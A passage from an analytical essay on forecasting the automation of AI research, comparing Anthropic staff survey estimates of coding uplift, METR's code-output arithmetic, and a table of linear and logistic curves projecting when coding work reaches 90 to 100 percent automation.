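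The AI Futures Project draws on two surveys of Anthropic staff. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, the median answer among 30 heavy users of the company's coding tool was an uplift of 1.25. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the geometric mean was 4. Uplift minus 1 therefore grew 12-fold in about seven months, doubling every two months. Taken at face value, that rate would have put the Automated Coder in September 2026, whereas Kokotajlo's own estimates in August still put it almost two years away. The timeline model's developers lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of the long-term trend. Kokotajlo used 5 months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower.

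Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but this doesn't necessarily make the slope too steep. If both groups overstated their total uplift by 20 percent, the true values would be about 1.04 and 3.33, and uplift minus 1 would have grown 56-fold instead of 12-fold. The slope would be too steep if enthusiasm grew between the surveys, or if part of the rise came from comparing different groups and different kinds of average.

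Other pairs of measurements have similar problems. The formula gives 99 percent by about June 2027 when applied to the two readings of Anthropic's index of research led by Claude, but the index's cut-off probably makes the slope between those readings too steep.

METR (2026) offers a way to estimate uplift from how much code researchers produce. If they spend half their time coding and AI multiplies their code by eight without helping with anything else, their output is multiplied by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. If they spend only 30 percent of their time coding, the multiplier is 1.9. This is serial uplift, meaning each researcher works faster, whereas Kwa's estimate for January 2026 expresses uplift as an increase in the number of researchers. In the AI Futures Model, speeding up every coder 2.8-fold is worth roughly as much as having eight times as many coders, so a slope calculated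 from both kinds of uplift would be meaningless.

### When the curve flattens near 100 percent

Even two perfect observations can't show what happens at the top of the curve. The next table fits four curves to exactly 20 percent at the start of 2025 and 37.5 percent at the start of 2026, with effective compute growing at a constant rate:

| Curve through both observations | Share at start of 2027 | 90% | 99% | 100% |
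|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 55% | start of 2029 | mid-2029 | mid-2029 |
| Logistic, levels off at 105% | 60% | autumn 2028 | end of 2029 | early 2030 |
| Logistic, levels off at 100% | 59% | early 2029 | late 2031 | never |
| Logistic, levels off at 90% | 58% | never | never | never |

The three logistic curves differ on whether full automation ever happens, but a third observation at the start of 2027 would have to be accurate to about one percentage point to tell them apart. The straight line and the logistic that levels off at 100 percent reach 90 percent within about a month of each other, but they reach 99 percent more than two years apart. Measurements of the overall share can distinguish between such curves only once AI has automated most of the work.

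Uplift has the same weakness. On the simple conversion, Kokotajlo's uplift threshold of 20 corresponds to 95 percent of coding tasks, and the forecast assumes that a company that has reached it no longer needs its programmers. A reader of the August update objected that AI could multiply programmers' work by any factor and still produce nothing without them. The reader argued that evidence that AI can complete whole projects without human help should therefore count for much more than evidence that it makes programmers faster.
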